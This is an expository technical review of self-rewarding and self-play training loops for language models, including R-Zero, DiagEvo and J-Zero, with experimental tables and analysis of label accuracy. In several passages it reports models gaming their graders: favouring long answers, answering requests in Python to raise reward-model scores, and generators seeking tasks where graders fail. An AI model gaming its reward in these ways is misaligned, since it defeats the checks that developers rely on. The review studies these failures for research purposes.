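*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) removed the separate reward model. The researchers first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading. The model had written the gradings itself, and the researchers kept only those that matched human rankings. Each round then had four steps.

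1. A fixed model writes new questions, using human-written ones as examples.
2. The model in training writes four answers to each question.
3. The same model grades every answer out of five, three times, and averages the grades.
4. The best and worst answers form a pair, and the model trains on the pairs with DPO (direct preference optimisation).

DPO uses the Bradley-Terry loss, but in place of a reward model's score it puts

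s(y) = λ log[π(y) / π_ref(y)]

where π is the model in training, π_ref is the model at the start of the round, and λ sets how strongly training holds the two together. Lowering the loss makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one. It also means that any DPO-trained model contains an implicit reward, since s(y) can score new answers. Doing without a separate reward model doesn't prevent overoptimisation: *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve from Gao and colleagues also fits DPO, with GPT-4's verdicts as the true reward.

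The table shows Yuan and colleagues' results. GPT-4 determined the win rates by comparing each model's answers to 805 prompts with GPT-4 Turbo's. Grading accuracy is the share of answer pairs that the model ranked in the same order as people.

| Model | Added training | Win rate | Grading accuracy | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Human-written answers | – | 65.1% | – |
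| Iteration 1 | Grading examples | 9.94% | 78.7% | 1,092 |
| Iteration 2 | 3,964 self-graded pairs | 15.38% | 80.4% | 1,552 |
| Iteration 3 | 6,942 self-graded pairs | 20.44% | 81.7% | 2,552 |

Only iterations 2 and 3 involve self-rewarding. The win rate doubled over those iterations, but grading accuracy rose by only 3 points, compared with 13.6 points from the examples screened using human rankings. The test set has 541 graded answers, an average of 2.85 per question, which gives roughly 500 pairs and a standard error of nearly two points. Rank correlations with the human verdicts also rose, so the grading probably improved slightly.

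Answers also more than doubled in length, and GPT-4 tends to favour long answers. Yuan and colleagues checked its verdicts by comparing answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model wrote each answer, and their judgements matched the trend.

The gains hardly extended to mathematics and logical reasoning. Between iterations 1 and 3, accuracy fell from 60.3% to 57.7% on school maths problems and from 35.5% to 31.9% on a test of factual questions. Yuan and colleagues conclude that their method mainly helps a model use its existing knowledge.

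### Repairs to the grading

In self-rewarding, the pairs consist of answers, so nothing trains the grading directly. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) adds pairs of verdicts. The model grades each answer 11 times, then acts as a "meta-judge", comparing pairs of those verdicts and picking the more accurate one in each. Another rule favours shorter answers when scores are close. Over four rounds, the length-adjusted win rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model rose from 22.9% to 39.4%. Self-rewarding with the same length rule reached 35.5%, so the meta-judge accounts for about four points of the gain.

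The meta-judge added a second layer of self-grading and, with it, another source of reward drift. It came to favor verdicts with higher scores, picking them 63% of the time in the first round and 97.7% in the second. The judge learned from these choices, and its average grade rose from 4.1 to over 4.7 out of five, which made good answers harder to tell from better ones. By the fourth round, leaving out ties, the judge agreed with GPT-4 on 79.3% of the pairs it had selected itself, compared with 78.4% without a meta-judge. Its lead was larger on pairs that GPT-4 had selected, at 59.5% to 53.1%, but there were only 170 of those.

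Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, target a different fault. The best-scoring and worst-scoring answers to a question may be equally good, in which case the label is noise, but DPO treats it as certain. In their method, the current model and the previous round's model both rank the same five answers. C is the share of pairs that the two models put in the same order, averaged over all questions. The loss is then

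C × L(chosen, rejected) + (1 − C) × L(rejected, chosen)

where L is the DPO loss. Ordinary DPO keeps pushing the two scores apart. This loss is lowest when the model prefers the chosen answer with probability C, so at C = 0.73 the target gap between the scores is about 1.

The reward in their main experiments is DPO's implicit score. With models of about 7 billion parameters, prompting for grades had worked so badly that accuracy fell in the first round. They trained on questions from five tests of reasoning and general knowledge, without the answers, and report these average accuracies for Llama 3:

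| Stage | Plain self-rewarding | CREAM |
|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 80.2 | 80.2 |
| Round 1 | 81.0 | 81.7 |
| Round 2 | 80.7 | 83.4 |
| Round 3 | 79.3 | 83.7 |
| Round 4 | 75.6 | 83.1 |
| Round 5 | 68.6 | 82.7 |

Most of the damage came after the second round, so a two-round experiment would not have shown it. CREAM prevents the collapse, but it stops improving after round 3.

The method's limits are clearer with Llama 2, an older and weaker model. In two rounds, plain self-rewarding lowered its average from 49.4% to 40.1%, while CREAM raised it to 50.5%. An outside reward model, helped by the tests' true labels, raised it to 59.4%. Llama 3 did slightly better with CREAM than with the outside reward. So checking for consistency can be enough when a model is already good at the task, but it helps a weak model little. It can also miss a bias that two successive models share, since they may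 agree perfectly.

A DPO-trained model has two internal rewards, the grade it gives when prompted and the implicit score. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found that these disagreed on about half of all pairs in each of three rounds, as often as two coin flips would. If their errors were independent, two rewards that were each right 70% of the time would disagree on 42% of pairs, and a 50% rate would mean that at least one did no better than chance.

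To fix this, Zhou and colleagues penalise disagreement between the two rewards during training and apply DPO only to pairs on which the rewards agree. In the 70% example, 84% of the agreed labels would be right, a useful gain from a filter that takes little compute. Errors shared by both rewards, such as a preference for long answers, would still pass, so they add a separate correction for length. They report a 14% improvement in the length-adjusted win rate of a 7-billion-parameter model.

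### When good and bad answers become too similar

As a policy improves, its worst answers improve too. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used an outside judge to score the chosen and rejected answers in ordinary self-rewarding, and found that the gap between their scores shrank ninefold over four rounds. DPO's update depends on the difference between the two answers, so it shrinks as they become alike, much as GRPO gets no learning signal from a group whose answers all get the same reward.

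Labels probably also become less reliable as the gap in quality between two answers shrinks. If a grader's chance of picking the better answer follows the Bradley-Terry curve, the share of correct labels falls from 86% to 55% when the true gap shrinks from 1.8 to 0.2.

The repair uses the original model's answers as the rejected ones when they score lower than the current model's. It also trains a temporary "future" model and uses its answers as the chosen ones when they score higher. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, the win rate was 29.4%, against 19.7% for ordinary self-rewarding with a similar amount of computation. Without the future model, the win rate was still 29.1%, so nearly all of the gain came from using the original model's answers as the rejected ones. With a 70-billion-parameter model, the advantage over ordinary self-rewarding was less than one point.

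This keeps the training signal strong, but the model still grades its own answers. When Wang and colleagues used a stronger outside judge instead, both ordinary self-rewarding and their method improved considerably.

### What the theory of self-rewarding proves

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, offer mathematical guarantees that repeated self-rewarding overcomes a poor start. Their reward, however, is not a judge's verdict. It is the logarithm of the probability that the model itself gives to an answer:

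r(y) = log π(y)

Each round raises this reward while a penalty of strength λ holds the new model near the old one. If training finds the exact optimum, the new probability of an answer y is proportional to π(y)^(1 + 1/λ), where π(y) is its old probability, so likely answers become more likely whether or not they are right. Suppose a model gives 60% to a wrong diagnosis and 40% to the right one. With λ = 1, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to one. The wrong diagnosis's probability rises to 69%, then 84%, then 96%.

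The theorem counts this as success. Fu and colleagues define failure as giving too little probability to the model's own most likely answer. After T rounds with n pairs each, the share of questions on which that answer has a probability of 1 − δ or less is, ignoring constants and logarithms, at most

[1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T − 1)/2)] / (γδ√n)

Here κ₀ is the average, over questions, of 1 divided by the starting model's probability for its top answer, so a large κ₀ means the starting model is unsure. The value c is the smallest probability that any model in the sequence gives its top answer, and γ is the smallest log-probability gap between the top answer and the runner-up. The κ₀ term shrinks exponentially as T grows, and Fu and colleagues think this is why self-rewarding works.

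By these definitions, though, c also covers the starting model, so κ₀ can't be larger than 1/c. The term that shrinks with extra rounds is therefore never larger than the term that stays, so extra rounds can at most halve the bound. A starting model with low confidence still weakens the guarantee through its effect on c.

The guarantee is also weak for long answers. If a model gives each of 100 tokens a probability of 90%, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.003%. At that probability, with 5,000 pairs per round, unless the top answer is more than 15 times as likely as any other, the bound exceeds 1 and so rules out nothing.

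The theory explains how a model can become more decisive without outside help. Greater decisiveness improves accuracy when the model's most likely answer is usually right, and majority-vote rewards depend on the same condition. The theory doesn't cover the systems of Yuan and colleagues or *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, where the reward is a written grade. It is consistent with the fall from 81.0% to 68.6% in the CREAM comparison, since a model can become more confident while becoming less accurate.

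### If the loop also writes the questions

The reward did not influence which questions came next in any of these main experiments. In a loop that updates its question generator, the reward model should go out of date sooner, because both the questions and the answers move away from its training data. A limit on KL divergence would miss part of this movement, because the policy's answers to old questions could stay almost unchanged while the loop fills with questions on which nobody has checked the reward model.

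Rewarding a generator for questions that are solved about half the time could make the labels worse, because a noisy grader can make a question look half-solved. The generator would then learn to write questions on which the grader is unreliable. CREAM's consistency check might catch some of these questions, but not those on which successive graders make the same mistake.

Restarting the policy each round was the most reliable choice in the experiments of Wolf and colleagues, where only comparisons labelled by the gold model carried over between rounds. Restarting would help less in a loop like MedGR², because old errors stay in the training set and a restarted policy would learn them again. To get the full benefit of a restart, the system would have to rescore its stored examples with each new reward model.

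Rescoring helps only if the new reward model is better than the old one, and in these experiments outside labels improved grading most reliably. Wolf and colleagues used 1,000 new comparisons per round. If each comparison took 3.3 minutes, as long as annotators needed per lung scan in the project on suspected clots, each round would require 55 hours of specialist work. J-Zero avoids this labeling work by training its reward model inside the loop.

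## R-Zero: invented problems labelled by majority vote

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) removes both the outside labels and the reward model. It uses two copies of one pretrained language model, a generator that invents maths problems and a policy that learns to solve them. The policy's most common answer to each problem becomes the answer key. With a 4-billion-parameter model, maths scores rose for three rounds and then fell, while the answer keys became less accurate every round.

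### One round

1. The generator writes a batch of problems, and the policy answers each one ten times. The most common answer becomes the pseudo-label. GRPO then trains the generator for up to five steps, with a higher reward the closer the pseudo-label's share of the answers is to half.
2. The updated generator writes 8,000 new problems. The policy again answers each one ten times, and a filter keeps the problems whose most common answer came up three to seven times.
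3. The generator stays fixed while GRPO trains the policy for up to 15 steps. An answer gets a reward of 1 if it matches the pseudo-label and 0 if it doesn't.

If p̂ is the share of answers that match the pseudo-label, the generator's reward is

1 − 2|p̂ − ½| − c/B

where B is the number of problems in the batch and c is the size of the cluster of similarly worded problems to which this one belongs. Negative totals count as zero. A problem on which five of the ten answers agree gets nearly 1, and one on which nine agree gets less than 0.2. The last term is a repetition penalty. In a batch of 128, each of 32 near-copies loses 0.25, so the generator can't do well by rewording one good problem.

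The repetition penalty and the filter both help. In first-round results with the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, leaving out the penalty lowered the maths average by 2.3 points. Leaving out the filter lowered the maths average by only 0.7 points, but it lowered scores on tests of general reasoning by about six.

Huang and colleagues justify the 50% target with the bound that Bae and colleagues proved. But R-Zero measures how often the policy agrees with itself, not how often it is right, so the generator gets the same reward whether half the answers to a problem agree on a wrong result or on the right one.

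### How a common mistake becomes the answer key

A problem from *Learning What to Practice* (Wei, Ding and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this. It asks for the sum of all real solutions to √(x + 6) = x. Squaring both sides gives two candidates, 3 and −2, but −2 doesn't satisfy the original equation, so the answer is 3. A policy that skips the final check adds the two candidates and answers 1.

Suppose six of ten attempts skip the check and answer 1, so the majority vote makes 1 the label. Agreement is 60%, so the problem passes the filter, and the generator gets a reward of about 0.8 for writing it. R-Zero then trains the policy on groups of five answers. If a group has three wrong answers of 1 and two right answers of 3, GRPO gives each wrong answer an advantage of +0.8 and each right one −1.2. This makes the policy less likely to check its candidates. Once eight in ten attempts skip the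 check, the filter rejects such problems as too easy, and nothing in the loop brings them back into training.

Harder problems make this more likely. Suppose the policy answers a problem five times and makes the same mistake whenever it is wrong. If each answer has an 80% chance of being right, the majority vote is right 94% of the time. At 60%, the vote is right 68% of the time, and at 40%, only 32%. Voting is more accurate than a single answer when the policy's most likely answer is right, and less accurate when it is wrong.

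If the wrong answers are scattered, the right one can win with far fewer than half the votes, which is why voting often works well in maths. But p̂ doesn't distinguish this case from one in which many answers share the same mistake and the wrong answer wins. The filter also removes problems on which nearly all answers agree, where the labels are probably most reliable.

### Scores and labels by round

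The table gives results for the 4-billion-parameter model. The maths average covers seven tests. Huang and colleagues estimated how many pseudo-labels were right by treating GPT-4o's answers as correct in one analysis and Gemini's in another.

| Round | Maths average | Labels right, GPT-4o as key | Labels right, Gemini as key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.6 | – | – |
| 1 | 48.1 | 79.0% | 71.0% |
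| 2 | 48.4 | 69.0% | 56.2% |
| 3 | 49.1 | 63.0% | 48.8% |
| 4 | 46.5 | – | 42.2% |

Most of the gain came in the first round. The next two added one point between them, which may be noise, and the fourth lost 2.5 points. A 0.6-billion-parameter model peaked after round 1. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the average rose from 49.2 to 53.4, 53.8 and 54.7 over the three rounds that Huang and colleagues report. Larger models seem to improve for more rounds, though R-Zero peaked at the second iteration when J-Zero used it as a baseline. *MM-Zero* (2026) reports that a similar loop for images and text, which also uses no external data, was still improving after five rounds.

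The gains carried over to other subjects, at least on exams with definite answers. The smaller Qwen model trained only on maths problems, but its average on three tests of general reasoning rose from 26.3 to 31.2.

The size of the measured gains depends on how researchers score the untrained model. On GSM8K, a test of school maths problems, Huang and colleagues measured 87.8% for the 4-billion-parameter model before training and 92.1% after. Wei and colleagues retested both versions and got 72.4% and 90.1%. The 15.4-point gap between the two scores for the untrained model suggests that one group marked down many answers for their format, so some of the reported improvement may come from the model learning to format its answers properly.

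Errors by GPT-4o and Gemini probably don't fully explain the decline in label accuracy. Both models presumably make more errors on harder problems too, and some of those errors would count against correct labels. Wei and colleagues therefore had people verify and correct the reference answers to 200 generated problems per round. In their version of the loop, run without their repairs, the vote's accuracy still fell from 83% in round 1 to 65% in round 5.

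Huang and colleagues attribute the decline in label accuracy to harder problems, but their evidence is weaker than it looks. The untrained policy is a fair measure of difficulty because it never changes, and it scored 48%, 52.5% and 44% on 200 problems from each of the three rounds. With samples of that size, chance could easily explain the four-point drop from the first round to the third, but not the 16-point drop in label accuracy. The problems may have become harder and the samples were too small to show it. Or the policy's mistakes may have become more alike, as they would if training kept rewarding the most common mistake.

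Bad labels may not be the only reason scores eventually fall. The smallest model began to decline when 71% of its labels were right, while the 4-billion-parameter model held its score with only 49% right. Huang and colleagues found no single label accuracy at which decline begins, and they suspect that model collapse also contributes. Using separate copies of the model for the two roles helped. When they used one model for both, its score peaked after one round and label accuracy fell to 33% by the third.

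### DiagEvo's memory of errors

Wei and colleagues' system, DiagEvo, keeps R-Zero's majority vote but changes which problems the generator writes. After each round, a separate frozen language model compares an answer that disagreed with the pseudo-label to one that matched it, finds where their reasoning first differs, and records the cause, such as "fails to check candidate solutions". The generator then bases some of its new problems on the recorded causes, favouring the most frequent ones. Once average agreement on the problems about a cause reaches 70%, DiagEvo marks that cause as mastered and stops targeting it directly.

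DiagEvo also has a stricter filter. The most common answer must have 25% to 75% of the votes and at least 1.6 times as many as the runner-up. With 12 votes, a problem passes if the top two answers get 6 and 3 votes, but fails if they get 6 and 4.

On the round-5 problems where the ordinary loop's vote was right 65% of the time, a policy trained with the memory reached 72%, and one trained with both the memory and the stricter filter reached 75%. These figures compare the policies on the same problems, but they don't measure the accuracy of the labels each policy trained on, because the memory also changes the training problems.

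With an 8-billion-parameter policy, the average over five maths tests rose to 72.3% in round 5, then fell to 72.0% and 71.4%. With the stricter filter but no memory, it peaked at 69.5% in round 3. So the memory raised the peak by 2.8 points and delayed it by two rounds.

A wrong majority can also corrupt the memory. If the pseudo-label for the square-root problem is 1, the diagnosing model is shown the correct attempt as the failed one, and may record the final check as the mistake. Training on that "weakness" would raise agreement on the wrong method, and 70% agreement would count as mastery. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that an error shared by most answers can pass their filter.

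They describe the method as label-free, but they used 600 labelled questions to tune its settings and to choose the best round of each run. Those labels are a valuable outside check because the loop's scores peak and then fall, so a hospital without a labelled validation set would have to guess when to stop training.

### Other repairs and what they change

*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding human examples as a repair. The generator's prompt includes zero to five of them for each problem it writes, and the policy also trains on them, with extra weight. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the average over nine tests of maths and general reasoning was 53.7% for R-Zero, 55.1% with a small human set and 56.7% with a larger one. A model trained on the full collection of 232,000 examples reached 56.0%.

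The "minimal" human data is 1% of the collection, or about 2,300 examples, in the small set and 5%, or 11,600, in the larger one. That is little for a field with hundreds of thousands of worked answers, but far more than is available for a rare disease with a few known cases per hospital. The invented problems are also still labelled by majority vote, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from better problems and how much from training the policy on correct human answers.

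*Beyond Uncertainty* (Selvendran and Zhang, 2026) instead rewards the generator for problems on which different models disagree. Its panel consists of one Qwen model sampled at two levels of randomness and a smaller Llama model. If Qwen always answers A and Llama always answers B, R-Zero would give the problem no reward because Qwen's answers all agree. The panel would split 2–1, which earns a disagreement score of 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1.

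This finds confident mistakes that a single model can't expose. It also rewards problems that Llama, the weaker model, gets wrong. The label still comes from a vote, so detecting a disagreement doesn't show which answer is right. Accuracy rose by an average of 1.34 points on three sets of competition problems and fell by 0.60 on GSM8K. The baseline was R-Zero after one round, and the new method ran an additional round of generator training, which may account for some of the gain.

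Deng, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization*, stop training the generator altogether. A frozen model writes 2,000 problems and then proposes up to five rewrites of each. The method always accepts a rewrite that makes the policy's answers more divided, and sometimes accepts one that makes them less so. The probability of acceptance is

min(1, e^(Δ/β))

where Δ is the change in the problem's score and β controls how readily a worse rewrite gets through. With the 4-billion-parameter model, rewriting raised the share of problems in the target range of difficulty from 51% to 69%. Deng and colleagues matched or slightly beat R-Zero's maths averages in 52% to 61% less time.

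Their control experiment, which trained the policy on unrewritten problems from the frozen generator, may be more informative than their method. After three rounds, the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 45.7%, compared with 45.9% for R-Zero, and the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 51.8%, compared with 52.9%. Training without an adaptive generator therefore achieved most of R-Zero's gain, even though the R-Zero runs used larger pools of problems. Adapting the generator mattered more in other experiments. DiagEvo, for example, scored 3.8 points lower in maths when its generator was frozen.

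A stronger generator seemed to help too. When Deng and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 to write and revise the problems, the 4-billion-parameter policy's average rose from 47.6% to 49.6%. Nearly all of that rise comes from one test, the 2024 AIME, where the score went from 6.7% to 20%, or four more correct answers out of 30.

Deng and colleagues also prove a bound on the policy's errors for an idealised version of their method. The bound can't go below the share of problems on which the starting policy's most common answer is wrong. Like Fu and colleagues' theorem on self-rewarding, it covers a policy that becomes more decisive without correcting its majority answers.

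*Co-Rewarding* (Zhang et al., 2026) is one of the few repairs that change the labels themselves. It either compares answers across reworded versions of a question or takes labels from a slowly updated copy of the policy. Zhang et al. report stable training and an average improvement of 3.31% over other self-rewarding methods on maths tests. Comparing answers would presumably miss a mistake that the model repeats across the reworded versions.

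### Correct labels, or real questions

R-Zero combines invented problems with unreliable labels, and either could be holding it back. Two other systems change one of these at a time.

*Absolute Zero* (2025) also uses invented tasks, but checks answers by running code instead of taking a majority vote. One model both proposes and solves the coding tasks, which involve predicting a program's output, finding an input that produces a given output, or writing a program that fits some examples. A wrong answer therefore isn't marked correct just because many attempts agree on it.

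Absolute Zero, whose labels are correct, scored lower in maths than R-Zero in the comparison by Huang and colleagues. It averaged 46.4% against R-Zero's 49.9% with the 4-billion-parameter model, and 52.7% against 53.7% with the larger one. But Absolute Zero practises on code and R-Zero on maths, so the subject may matter more than the labels in a maths test. Yu and colleagues write that both systems often level off early or get worse. If so, invented tasks cause problems even when their labels are correct. Yu and colleagues suggest that a model with fixed knowledge keeps returning to familiar kinds of task.

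*Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) also trains a policy on its own labels, but for questions that already exist. The policy labels a fixed pool of maths questions over three rounds, and its labels become more accurate each round as it improves. R-Zero keeps generating new questions on which the policy's answers are most divided, so an improving policy doesn't guarantee better labels.

So self-labelling doesn't have to get worse with repetition. The decline seems to come from selecting the loop's questions by how much the policy's own answers to them differ. A direct test would be to train two policies on the same R-Zero problems, one with majority-vote labels and one with labels checked by people, and see whether the second also declines after round 3.

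### Voting on a diagnosis

Huang and colleagues chose maths because its answers are objective and a vote can label them without any external check. Correct solutions to an equation usually end in the same number, so matching answers are easy to count, which is harder with diagnoses because two correct ones may share no words.

Suppose ten answers to a case include "pulmonary embolism" three times, "PE" twice, "blood clot in the lung" once and "pneumonia" four times. Six answers name the same condition, but a program that counts identical strings would choose pneumonia. It would also calculate 40% agreement instead of 60%, which distorts both the difficulty filter and the generator's reward.

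Another model could group synonyms before the vote, but that model would be a judge and would make errors of its own. For example, it would have to decide whether "acute coronary syndrome" matches "heart attack". The first term also covers unstable angina, which is not a heart attack, so whether the two answers should count as one depends on what the question is for.

Grouping synonyms doesn't help when most of the answers are wrong. Wilson's disease, a rare disorder in which copper builds up in the body, can look like autoimmune hepatitis. If the policy recognises it in 30% of attempts and answers autoimmune hepatitis in the rest, adding votes makes the label worse, since a vote of five is right 16% of the time and a vote of eleven only 8%. Training on that label then makes the policy less likely to answer Wilson's disease the next time. Hospitals most need extra data for diagnoses like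 this one.

A well-posed maths problem has a right answer even if every attempt misses it, but an invented medical case with fever, cough and chest pain may fit several diagnoses equally well. R-Zero's reward would favour such a case because it is ambiguous. A scan or biopsy could distinguish between the diagnoses in a real patient, but an invented patient can't be tested.

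## J-Zero: training the reward model inside the loop

Majority voting doesn't work for grading a travel plan or a resignation letter, so a loop that trains on open-ended tasks usually needs a learned reward. J-Zero, which Chu and colleagues released in August 2026, retrains its reward model every round on pairs of answers whose ranking should follow from how the system produced them. Its scores rose for ten rounds, compared with two for R-Zero. But a control run that never updated the reward model achieved most of the gain, and the reward model had already been trained on 26 million preference pairs before the loop began.

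### Open-ended loops with a fixed reward model, or none

*Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) keeps the reward model fixed. A single 3-billion-parameter Llama model acts as generator or policy, depending on its prompt. The policy's reward is the score of its answer, and the generator's is the negative of the average score, so the generator gains from requests that the policy handles badly.

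After this training, the model beat its original version on 40.6% of the 805 everyday prompts in AlpacaEval. Ties count separately, so two equal models would each win about a third. RL on an existing dataset of prompts did about as well, at 40.9%.

These results depended on the reward model. With an older one, the policy learned to answer most requests in Python, whether or not they called for code, and higher rewards didn't bring higher AlpacaEval scores. Kuba and colleagues switched to a better reward model and added a second score from a frozen copy of the starting model, which grades each exchange against seven criteria. They acknowledge that, without checkable answers, the quality of the reward model limits how far the policy can improve.

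Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *G-Zero*, do without a reward model. Their generator writes a question and a hint. The policy answers once with the hint and once without, and DPO trains it to prefer the hinted answer. (The paper calls the policy the "generator".) The generator's main reward measures how much less likely the unaided answer becomes when the hint is in the prompt:

δ = (1/T) Σₜ [log π(aₜ | q, a₁ … aₜ₋₁) − log π(aₜ | q, h, a₁ … aₜ₋₁)]

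where q is the question, h is the hint, and a₁ to a_T are the tokens of the unaided answer. In the first round's training data, δ averaged about 0.05, so a typical hint made each token about 5% less likely.

A large δ shows that the hint changed the answer, but not whether the change was an improvement. A misleading hint can make a correct answer less likely, and DPO would then train the policy towards the wrong one. The method's theoretical guarantee also weakens as more pairs are mislabelled. Over two rounds, the average of seven scores rose from 33.95 to 35.43 for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 42.77 to 43.90 for a Llama model of the same size. Four of the seven scores come from a single test of instruction following.

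### One round of J-Zero

J-Zero's generator and policy start as copies of the same Qwen3 base model, with either 4 or 8 billion parameters. The reward model is an 8-billion-parameter model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). Each round has three stages.

1. The generator trains for five steps. It writes tasks, the policy answers each one several times, and the reward model scores the answers from 0 to 1.
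2. The generator then stays fixed and writes a larger pool of tasks. The system keeps those on which the policy's scores vary most, and the policy trains on them for 15 steps of GRPO.
3. The reward model trains for eight steps on new preference pairs.

For a task in the right format, the generator's reward is

max(0, 1 − r̄ − λc/N)

where r̄ is the average score of the policy's answers and λc/N is R-Zero's repetition penalty for a batch of N tasks, multiplied by an adjustable strength λ. A badly formatted task gets −1 or less.

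R-Zero's generator is rewarded for tasks that the policy solves about half the time, whereas J-Zero's is rewarded for tasks on which the policy scores as low as possible. J-Zero's reward therefore favours impossible tasks. After 1,000 iterations of Language Self-Play, which has a similar reward, the generator produced a request for a submarine that could dive to 100 metres on a 12-litre scuba tank.

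Choosing tasks by the spread of their answers' scores counteracts this. Scores between 0 and 1 with an average of r̄ can't have a standard deviation above √(r̄(1 − r̄)). The limit is 0.5 when the average is 0.5, but only 0.14 when the average is 0.02. So although a task on which every answer fails earns the generator a high reward, the policy is unlikely to train on it. However, a reward model that reacts to formatting would also give widely varying scores to equally good answers.

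### Pairs whose order is known in advance

Self-rewarding can reinforce the grader's mistakes, so Chu and colleagues wanted labels that didn't depend on the reward model's scores. They constructed two kinds of pairs using tasks held out from the policy's training.

For a role pair, the policy and the generator answer the same task. The policy's answer counts as better because only the policy has trained to answer tasks.

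To build a subtask pair, the generator splits a task into three to five parts, the policy answers each part with the whole task as context, and the generator combines the results. The combined answer counts as better than the policy's direct answer. This follows iterated amplification, proposed by Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei in 2018, in that a weak solver may handle the easy parts of a problem more reliably than the whole.

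Role pairs are meant to teach the reward model to recognise answers below the policy's current level, and subtask pairs to recognise answers above it. The reward model trains on equal numbers of both with the Bradley-Terry loss. At 64 pairs per step, it trains on 512 pairs per round and about 5,100 over ten rounds.

An earlier method also relied on pairs in which one answer was presumed worse. In *Self-Taught Evaluators*, Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) had a model alter a question slightly and answer the altered version, then used that answer as the worse one for the original question. Five rounds raised a 70-billion-parameter judge's score on RewardBench, a test of reward models, from 75.4 to 88.3. Its agreement with people on another test rose only from 77.8% to 78.9%. An answer to the wrong question is almost always worse, so the labels are fairly reliable, but a judge may learn little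 from them about choosing between two reasonable answers to the right question. J-Zero's pairs are closer to the comparisons that matter during training, but their labels are less certain.

The role pairs also depend on the reward model indirectly. The policy and generator start out identical, and the policy's answers diverge from the generator's mainly because the policy is trained to raise the reward model's score. If the policy learns to write long answers because they score well, the role pairs will tend to have long preferred answers and short rejected ones, and the reward model may learn to favour length even more.

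Length bias is a common problem in such loops. When *SCOPE* (2026), a system that writes open-ended tasks from documents, ran without a length control, its answers kept getting longer because the judge tended to score longer ones higher. Subtask pairs could make this worse, since an answer combined from several parts is probably longer than a direct one.

### How often the labels were right

Chu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model outside the loop, compare the two answers in every pair used to train the reward model in the 4-billion-parameter run. Claude saw each pair in both orders, and ties didn't count. The table shows how often Claude agreed with the label. The last row is calculated from the other two, since each round used equal numbers of both kinds of pair.

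| Pairs | Round 1 | Later rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Role pairs | 87.9% | about 66% |
| Subtask pairs | 21.1% | 70–80% |
| Both together | 54.5% | about 68–73% |

Chu and colleagues attribute the decline for role pairs to harder tasks, on which the policy and the generator both do badly. Another possible explanation is that the figure started high because many early role pairs compared an intact answer with a broken one. Base models often repeat themselves or run on past the end of an answer, and Claude was instructed that such answers should lose heavily. Once the policy stops producing broken answers, that distinction is no longer useful.

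Agreement on subtask pairs stayed below half for three rounds. Chu and colleagues' explanation is that splitting a task helps only when the policy can solve the parts reliably. Some tasks may also be poorly suited to splitting. For a character sketch of an eighteenth-century aristocrat, the generator's subtasks were to define the character's appearance, age and status, personality and backstory, and then to craft the tone and style. A sketch written in that order could easily read like a list of traits.

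In other experiments, this many wrong labels did serious damage. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained two reward models on human preferences after randomly swapping some of the labels. The smaller model's average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers halved when 16% of labels were wrong, and the larger model's halved at 33%. With half the labels swapped, accuracy fell to chance and scores tracked answer length more closely. When Wu used that reward model to pick the best of up to 64 answers, the scores of its picks rose with the number of candidates, but the picks were no better than answers chosen at random.

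*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) reports that reward models keep their accuracy until 30% to 40% of labels are wrong. This is compatible with Wu's result because random errors shrink the gap between two scores before they change which score is higher. In J-Zero's first round, about 45% of the labels were wrong according to Claude's verdicts, which would leave very little signal for a reward model trained only on those labels.

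The errors were also systematic. The combined answer is always the preferred one in subtask pairs, so a reward model that can recognise combined answers by their style may learn to score that style higher, whether or not the answer is good. The policy would then learn to write in that style.

There is little sign that this happened. The reward model's accuracy on an outside benchmark rose every round. The run with a frozen reward model also stayed close to the full system for the first three rounds, so the early updates seem to have made little difference either way. The updates were small, and the model had already been trained on millions of pairs, which may have protected it. *A Tiny, Exact Lab for Judge-Policy Self-Play*, a toy simulation of a policy and judge that train together, also suggests that slower judge updates help.

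More surprisingly, a run that trained the reward model only on subtask pairs averaged 36.62 across checkable and open-ended tests, compared with 37.59 for the full system and 34.54 with a frozen reward model. A run with only role pairs scored 35.95. Subtask pairs therefore contributed more than role pairs, even though their labels were mostly wrong for three rounds while the role pairs' labels were mostly right throughout. The later, better labels may have undone the early damage. It is also possible that part of the gain doesn't depend on correct labels, which a run with randomly ordered pairs could test.

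An obvious improvement would be to leave out subtask pairs until the policy can solve the subtasks, but this requires knowing when it can. Chu and colleagues found the turning point using Claude, a much stronger model than any in the loop. In another field, it might come later than round four, or never.

### Ten rounds of improvement

The table shows each method's best results with the two Qwen models. The checkable score combines seven maths tests, three general reasoning tests and one instruction-following test. The open-ended score averages AlpacaEval, the harder Arena-Hard, and a creative-writing test.

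| Method | 4B, checkable | 4B, open-ended | 8B, checkable | 8B, open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44.91 | 9.58 | 50.67 | 13.23 |
| G-Zero | 47.41 | 10.89 | 53.07 | 15.31 |
| R-Zero | 49.64 | 12.66 | 54.99 | 15.54 |
| J-Zero, frozen reward model | 52.72 | 16.37 | – | – |
| J-Zero | 54.38 | 20.81 | 58.55 | 23.41 |

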